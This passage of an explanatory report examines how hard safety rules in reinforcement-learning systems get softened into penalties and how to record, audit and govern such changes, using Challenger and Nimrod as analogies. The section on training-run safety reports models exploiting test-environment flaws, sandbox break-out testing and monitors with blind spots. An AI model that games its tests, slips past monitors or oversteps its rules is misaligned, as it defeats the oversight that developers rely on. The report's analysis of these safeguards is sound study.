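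In training, this requirement became a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. The penalty is the same for the 21st step as for the first, so the number 20 has no role in training. In the test, it is a limit on the average number of unsafe steps per mission. Over 1,000 trial missions, the vehicle spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, and Imrie and colleagues count the requirement as met. However, the average would be almost the same if the vehicle spent 21 steps there in three missions out of four and none in the rest. The published results don't show how many missions exceeded 20.

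A separate verification team, whose plan the developers could not see, then started 250 missions close to the obstacle. The average rose to 23.48 steps, above even the softened limit, and Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans. The process therefore detected a weak policy but didn't flag that a limit on each mission had become a limit on the average.

The original AMLAS has a suitable place for such a warning. An example about stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with three requirements. The system must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. The team replaces all three with a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, and must explain why that score is good enough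 for each requirement. Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle's requirements needed no translation, so nobody had to write such a justification, but they ask developers to log the reward function and any cost function. A softening record would add one line to that log, noting that the limit of 20 steps on any mission is now an average of 20 and that nobody has counted the missions that exceed 20 steps.

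### Existing documents that supply the parts

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a team keeps updating after it releases a system. Its six sections cover basic details, the goal of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. The designers report whether they scaled several terms to form a single objective and how they chose the scaling. For the warehouse robot, this answer would include the penalty of 5,000.

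The maintenance section of a Reward Report has a schedule for revisiting the report, a list of events that should prompt an earlier revision, and a changelog with the date and reason for each change. A softening record can reuse all three. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation. But a Reward Report starts from the reward, so the penalty appears as one term among several, and none of the report's questions cover which rule it replaced. Mehta and colleagues, who include Gilbert, add that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance over time.

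Besanson's SARC format starts from the rule instead. Each rule has five fields: its source (such as a law or contract), its class, a condition that a program can test, the point at which the system checks it, and the response if the check fails. The class can be hard, soft, or "escalation", which means a person must decide. Besanson also requires a stated threshold for each check, because a stricter check causes more false alarms and a looser one misses more violations.

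In this format, softening a rule changes its class from hard to soft. A reader who sees only the current version can't tell whether the rule was always soft. Besanson therefore also recommends giving each rule an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history.

Since the declarations are machine-readable, a program can compare them with a trace, a record of everything the system did. Besanson's checker goes through the trace four times:

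- It looks for rules that applied to an action but that the system never evaluated.
- It confirms that the system checked each rule at a suitable point. A hard rule, for example, must not exist only as an instruction in a prompt.
- It compares the system's response with the declared one.
- It verifies that each action traces back to people and agents with the authority to take it.

In Besanson's purchasing example, a manager has 600 seconds to decide on a large order before the system must refuse it. If an order went through after 700 seconds without the manager's answer, the checker's third pass would report it. The checker needs only the declarations and the trace, so an outside auditor can run it without access to the model.

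Conventional software engineering has a closer precedent for recording permission to break a rule. The MISRA guidelines, which began in the British car industry, restrict how programmers use languages such as C. A project that wants to break a "required" rule must write a *deviation record* and have someone with authority approve it. The record identifies the rule and the code concerned, and gives the reason, a risk assessment and any precautions. MISRA also has "mandatory" rules, which allow no deviations. A softening record could likewise list the rules that nobody may soften.

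A MISRA deviation usually concerns code that a reviewer can read, so an approval and a good reason may be enough when the piece of code is small. A softened rule also needs a test result, because softening it changes how the whole policy learns, and no reviewer can work out the effect from the weights of a neural network.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. This includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Replacing a hard rule with a penalty is arguably both a design choice and a trade-off. But Annex IV has no separate item for softened rules, so a provider might describe the reward function in general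 terms and leave out the original rule.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The warehouse robot's log would show a violation, but not the team's decision to allow such violations with a penalty.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

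### Safety cases for training runs

The warehouse team could train its robot in a simulator, where a violation hurts nobody. Developers of the most capable language models can't assume training is harmless, because a model that acts through software tools may cause damage while it is still being trained. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about safety cases for such models "nascent".

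OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning runs on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend the following:

- Developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments.
- They should keep models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and have the models themselves try to break out so that the developers can find gaps.
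- A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.
- Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

The guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and say it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

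The first recommendation is an example of softening. A developer wants a model never to exploit its test environment, but training only penalizes exploitation, and the sandbox and monitor handle the cases where the penalty fails. An entry in a softening record would list the rule, the penalty, both safeguards and the monitor's measured miss rate. The transcripts are an event log rather than a softening record, but the same uneditable storage would suit both.

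### What the record makes possible

A reviewer who joins the project can use the record to see which rules have changed from "never" to "rarely". Without a record, the reviewer has to compare the original specification with the training code and notice that a penalty doesn't prohibit anything. Imrie and colleagues published both the original limit and the averaged result for the delivery vehicle, but several pages apart.

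A record also makes it easy to check whether each lost guarantee has a replacement. Huang does this for language-model agents with a ledger of obligations. The ledger records in advance what evidence would satisfy each obligation: a guarantee for every run, a clean result on a named set of tests, or an upper bound on risk. It then marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

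The phone-company agent repeatedly restored lines with expired contracts, so the ledger lists the rule against this as not established. When the same agent runs behind a gate that refuses such requests, the ledger lists the rule as established for every run, provided all the relevant requests go through the gate. Huang keeps these results separate because a guarantee for the system with the gate doesn't apply to the system without it.

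The warehouse record would likewise have three lines for the crossing zone. "Never" is not established for the policy alone. A limit of 0.05% is established for August's foot traffic. "Never" is established for the robot with its shield only if the shield's four assumptions hold. A softened rule with neither a test nor a monitor would have an empty line, which is much easier to spot than a report missing from a folder.

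Finally, a record helps people trace later changes. Suppose an engineer halves the penalty from 5,000 to 2,500 to stabilise training, and a year later a colleague halves it again to 1,250. The first change is harmless because the penalty is still above 1,999. The second looks just as minor, but it lets the agent gain reward by taking the shortcut again. If the entry gives the 1,999 figure and the reason for it, the colleague has a chance to notice the problem. If nobody notices and someone gets hurt, investigators can look up when the penalty was changed and who approved it.

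### What it leaves unchanged

A policy trained with a penalty of 5,000 behaves the same whether or not the entry exists. The entry can make a difference only if someone acts on it, for example if the safety manager refuses the change or asks for more tests.

The entry may also contain mistakes. In the paper by Imrie and colleagues, the reward formula subtracts a penalty, but the paper lists the penalty for a collision as −10. As printed, the formula therefore gives the vehicle a bonus of 10 for hitting the obstacle. The formulas for verification swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and allow the vehicle to reach the goal on at most 10%. These are almost certainly slips in the write-up, because the trained vehicle reached its goal on about 60% of missions and collided on about 5%. But a program that checked traces against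 the printed formulas would reject this vehicle and could accept one that crashed most of the time. A team can avoid such errors by copying the penalty into the record automatically from the training settings, and by testing each formula on a few made-up traces, including a crash that it should reject.

A rule may be copied without error and still be the wrong rule. Besanson warns that if a condition misses a class of harmful actions, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification". Sterling raises the same concern about the ledger of agent decisions, because the supervising program will enforce a badly specified rule just as it would a good one.

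Softening a rule also makes the trace check easier to pass. Suppose the declaration for the crossing zone now reads "soft, log each violation". If the robot drives through the zone next to a person and logs the event, the trace can pass all four of Besanson's checks, because the robot did what the current declaration allows. An auditor who wants to know how often the robot broke the original rule has to rerun the check with the wording from the first row of the entry.

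## How keeping such a record can do harm

A record of softened rules can make a breach look orderly, as in the audit of the crossing zone. It can also mislead its readers, help attackers and discourage engineers from speaking up. Most of the evidence for these risks comes by analogy from spaceflight, military aviation and laboratory experiments.

### Exceptions that become routine

A record of past approvals can do harm by supplying precedents for new exceptions. If an exception is easier to approve once someone has already accepted it, and if people treat every run without an accident as evidence that the exception is safe, a series of approvals will tend to loosen a rule further than anyone would have agreed to at the start.

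The best-documented example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. All seven people on board died. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

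A 1977 NASA rule required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission successfully after a failure. Tests then showed that the second ring in a booster joint might not seal if the first one failed. In December 1982, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, stopped classing the second ring as a reliable backup, so the joint no longer met the rule. NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

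In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, although their model predicted at most 0.090, and the second ring was damaged too. In July, Marshall's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*, a status for problems that engineers must resolve or explain before a flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row and, by his own testimony, for Challenger's last flight.

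The design originally allowed no erosion of the rings. When they began to erode, engineers calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches and found in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The standard had shifted from allowing no erosion to accepting it with a margin of about 5%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the archives and concluded that Mulloy had followed the rules, although the Commission's members had treated the waivers as a way of ignoring one. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains that a launch constraint at NASA triggered an extra review and did not by itself stop a flight, and that a waiver was the signed document that completed the review. After each flight with damage, engineers saw a sign of danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight turned that decision into a precedent. Vaughan calls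 this process the *normalization of deviance*.

Routine use also weakened the words for danger. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared on charts for parts all over the shuttle, and more than 700 parts shared the boosters' official category for catastrophic failure. When an engineer warned of catastrophe in a memo, colleagues read the word as the name of a category. To convey real worry, people spoke of "a bad day" instead.

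Vaughan's account is more worrying than the Commission's for anyone keeping a record of softened rules, because in hers people filled in the forms correctly and the disaster still happened. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of her account persuasive but objects that following procedures doesn't prove good faith, since people can use rules as cover. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, argues that calling the launch a mistake hides the choices behind it, since managers could have listened to the engineers who objected the night before and could have told the crew about the O-rings.

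Allinson also repeats an argument by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission. If a bridge beam is not supposed to crack at all, any crack means the design has failed, so a crack a third of the way through does not show a safety factor of three. The same applies to an absolute rule. If the warehouse robot must never share the zone with a person, then 5 violations in 10,000 trips break the rule and leave no safety margin, however stable that rate is.

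The waivers did not cause the erosion, though, and secrecy may have done more damage than the paperwork. The Presidential Commission found that the top two levels of shuttle management knew nothing of the launch constraint or its six waivers. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Vaughan, however, holds that everyone knew about the recurring damage and believed it was acceptable. She adds that thick packages of charts were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review. If she is right, sending the waivers to more people would not have been enough.

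### Paperwork that passes for safety

Managers who see a finished record may assume that someone has dealt with the dangers it lists, even if those dangers are marked as unaddressed.

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. The inquiry's 2009 report, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, calls this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

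BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups may overlap, so the total may be less than 70%. According to the same summary, the safety case became a box-ticking exercise because many people assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was "safe anyway". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

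A record of softened rules can look complete when tests are missing, because writing "to be tested" fills the test field just as a result would. A record with 20 entries could have every field filled and still lack test results for 8 of them. A team can reduce this risk by stating on the first page how many softened rules have no working replacement, so that a manager who reads only that page will see the number.

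The analogy is limited because the Nimrod safety case was bad work, which makes it poor evidence against good records. It was also not the only cause of the accident. *The Nimrod Review* describes a ministry that prioritized financial targets, including a 20% cut in output costs within five years. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry proposed making safety cases succinct, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", rather than abandoning them.

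### Disclosure that loosens conduct

People who have disclosed a problem may feel freer to act on it, since they have given fair warning. If their readers don't become cautious enough to make up for this, disclosure leaves the readers worse off.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that tested this by having students estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate answers. Advisers, who could study the jars closely, gave them suggestions. In one group, the advisers earned more if the estimators were accurate. In two other groups, they earned more if the estimators guessed high, and in one of these the estimators learned about that incentive.

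Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion from about \$20 to about \$24. The estimators became more sceptical, answering about \$6 below the advice instead of about \$3, but their answers still rose from about \$17 to about \$18. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the estimators worse off.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). However, the advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, more of them avoided it, and their advice was less biased.

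This evidence is by analogy and comes from one-off tasks with small payments. An engineer who softens a rule doesn't usually profit from each violation, and a safety manager can ask for more tests, which the estimators could not do. The 2014 result also suggests that a record might help if the team must write its entry before it chooses the penalty, when it can still decide to keep the hard rule. A team that writes the entry afterwards has little left to change and may simply feel that it has done its duty.

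### Short lists that look like safe systems

A record can list only the cases where somebody noticed that a hard rule had been turned into a penalty. If readers treat the number of entries as a measure of risk, a careless team will look safer than a careful one.

One direct example is the delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested, whose 20-step limit became an average without anyone flagging the change. Other softenings are easy to miss because they look like ordinary engineering. Discounting reduces the penalty for late violations. A checker that relies on a camera replaces the condition "a person is there" with "the camera detects a person". If the training program clips all penalties at 10, the warehouse record will list a penalty of 5,000 when the robot receives only 10.

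NASA's records had gaps of this kind. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, but Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system the following year, though it entered other faults. The 1985 launch constraint applied to the nozzle joint. The tracking report for the joints between the booster's segments contained no constraint, so a manager searching for constraints would not have found the type of joint that failed on Challenger.

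A team can estimate how many softenings it has missed. Two reviewers search the code separately, and the team counts how many softenings both of them found. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ softenings, and $m$ appear on both lists, then the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

If one reviewer finds 10 softenings and another finds 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14 different ones, so about 6 are probably still missing. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and software engineers have borrowed it to estimate undiscovered bugs. It assumes that every softening is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If neither reviewer thinks of discounting as a softening, the estimate will be too low.

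The record should also state where the reviewers looked. If they reviewed only the reward function, an empty list is too reassuring, and the record should instead say "No softenings found in the reward function; checker and training settings not reviewed."

### Attackers, courts and candour

An entry that helps a safety manager may also help an attacker. A thief could learn from the warehouse entry that standing within 9 metres of the crossing zone will stop the robot before it reaches the zone. A saboteur could learn that the shield relies on sensor data no more than half a second old, and interfere with the wireless link. For a language model, a list of the requests that a monitor often misses would show people what to try. If the list ended up in training data, the model might learn from it.

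These risks follow from what an entry contains, but their size is hard to judge because attackers can also find weak points by trial and error. The usual precaution is to restrict access, but this can keep information from people who need it. In the Challenger case, senior managers didn't know about the constraint on the boosters, even though nobody had classified it as secret. A reasonable compromise is to show the original rule, its replacement and the test result to everyone who relies on the system, and to show the monitor's thresholds and known blind spots only to the people who maintain it.

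Lawyers may also want to see these entries, and in American and English civil cases, courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents. If the robot injured a worker, an entry in which the site safety manager approved replacing "never" with a penalty would suggest that the company knew about the danger. Engineers who expect this may write vaguely or leave the entry out, although the penalty would still be in the training files and the discussion in people's emails. How a court would treat such an entry is uncertain and depends on the country. The entry could also help the company by showing that it tested the robot and installed a shield.

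People also stay silent for reasons other than fear of lawyers. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, came to believe that the company should stop shipping booster motors until it fixed the seals, and he told colleagues on the team working on the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. A company could similarly protect engineers who report that a rule was softened without being recorded. This would reduce accountability somewhat, so the protection should cover the person who reports the omission but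 not a manager who approves a softening and then hides it.

### Entries that outlive their policy

An entry describes a particular policy at a particular time. If the team retrains the policy and nobody updates the entry, readers will apply an old test result to a new system without seeing anything wrong in the entry.

Gilbert and colleagues make this argument about documentation for AI systems in general. They note that users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same when the model changes, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI moved it to successive GPT models. They think even a new document for each version is not enough, because updates can undermine earlier efforts to limit harm. The space shuttle program also had a similar problem with outdated documents. Marshall stopped treating the second O-ring as a reliable backup in 1982, but several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still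 listed it as one long afterwards.

Suppose the warehouse team retrains its robot on the first of every month. The crossing-zone entry dates from 1 October and expires on 31 March, so by then five newer policies will have been in use. The test of 6,000 clean trips applies to none of them. Repeating it in the real warehouse would take 60 days, so each policy would be replaced before its test was finished. The team would have to retrain less often or test in simulation, where the simulated people may not behave like real ones.

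The team can easily detect some outdated entries by storing a *hash* in each one, a short code calculated from the policy file that changes if the file does. When the robot starts up, a program compares the stored hash with that of the installed policy and marks the entry as out of date if they differ. This catches retraining, but not a change in foot traffic or a new habit among the warehouse staff.

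### Remedies and their price

An expiry date is the obvious protection against exceptions becoming permanent, because someone has to look at the entry again. But this protection can be weak. Before the Challenger accident, each waiver of the launch constraint covered only one flight, and Mulloy renewed it every time. Renewal needs to be harder than the first approval. A team could require new test data for the first renewal and a more senior signature for the second. This takes staff time, much of which will go to harmless entries.

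Approval by someone outside the project addresses a different part of the problem, which is that Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. A board member quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

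But outsiders know less about the system and depend on insiders for information. Vaughan found that NASA's external safety reviewers seldom heard about a problem unless the agency's own engineers had rated it serious. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, and still failed. An outside approver for the warehouse robot would need direct access to the training code and a budget for separate tests, which is expensive, particularly for a small company.

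A cap on open entries is meant to stop exceptions from piling up. TIME reported that Columbia had a thick sheaf of waivers, although a member of the investigating board told the magazine that many were legitimate. The whole shuttle programme had nearly 6,000. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that a two-year review reduced the number to about 500. That total alone doesn't show how many of the problems engineers had fixed.

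People may close entries just to meet a cap. In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to ask that the O-ring problems be closed and gave 17 reasons, including tests that nobody had done yet. When the Commission asked him why he would close a problem that his team was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

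Mulloy and a colleague said that they rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy blamed this error for keeping the constraint out of the readiness review for Challenger. His explanation doesn't quite fit the dates, because the main review had already taken place on 15 January. The tracking system listed the problem as closed when Challenger took off. A team that sets a cap should therefore close an entry only by restoring the original rule or retiring the system.

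Blocking release until each softened rule has a test or a monitor is probably the most effective of these measures, because it affects which policies go into use. But a bad test satisfies the requirement as easily as a good one. A team in a hurry could run 300 clean trips and fill in the field, but the resulting bound of 1% is 20 times the violation rate of a robot that always takes the shortcut. The required bound therefore has to be set before testing starts. A block can also delay improvements. If a new policy fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, testing keeps the faulty policy in use for longer. The team therefore needs an emergency procedure for faster release, and using it may become routine.

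### Compared with keeping no record

The safety rules remain penalties whether or not anyone keeps a record of the change. Not keeping one slightly reduces the legal and security problems and avoids the false comfort of a tidy list, but it leaves reviewers and investigators with less evidence. Vaughan could challenge the official account of the Challenger disaster because NASA had left more than 122,000 pages of documents in the archives.

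A record does more harm than good overall only if it changes what people do for the worse. Suppose a team without a record softens $n$ rules, all equally risky. With a record, approval becomes routine and the team softens $n'$ rules, but reviewers notice a share $f$ of them and either restore the rule or add a monitor that works. The record then reduces the total risk if

$$n'\,(1-f) < n$$

If reviewers correct half of the entries, a team that would have softened 10 rules without a record can soften up to 19 with one, and the record will still help. No published study seems to have measured either quantity for softened rules, but the inequality shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether a reviewer can refuse. If nobody has the authority to reject an entry or delay a release, $f$ is close to zero. If the form then makes softening easier and the team softens even one extra rule as a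 result, the system is more dangerous than it would have been without a record.
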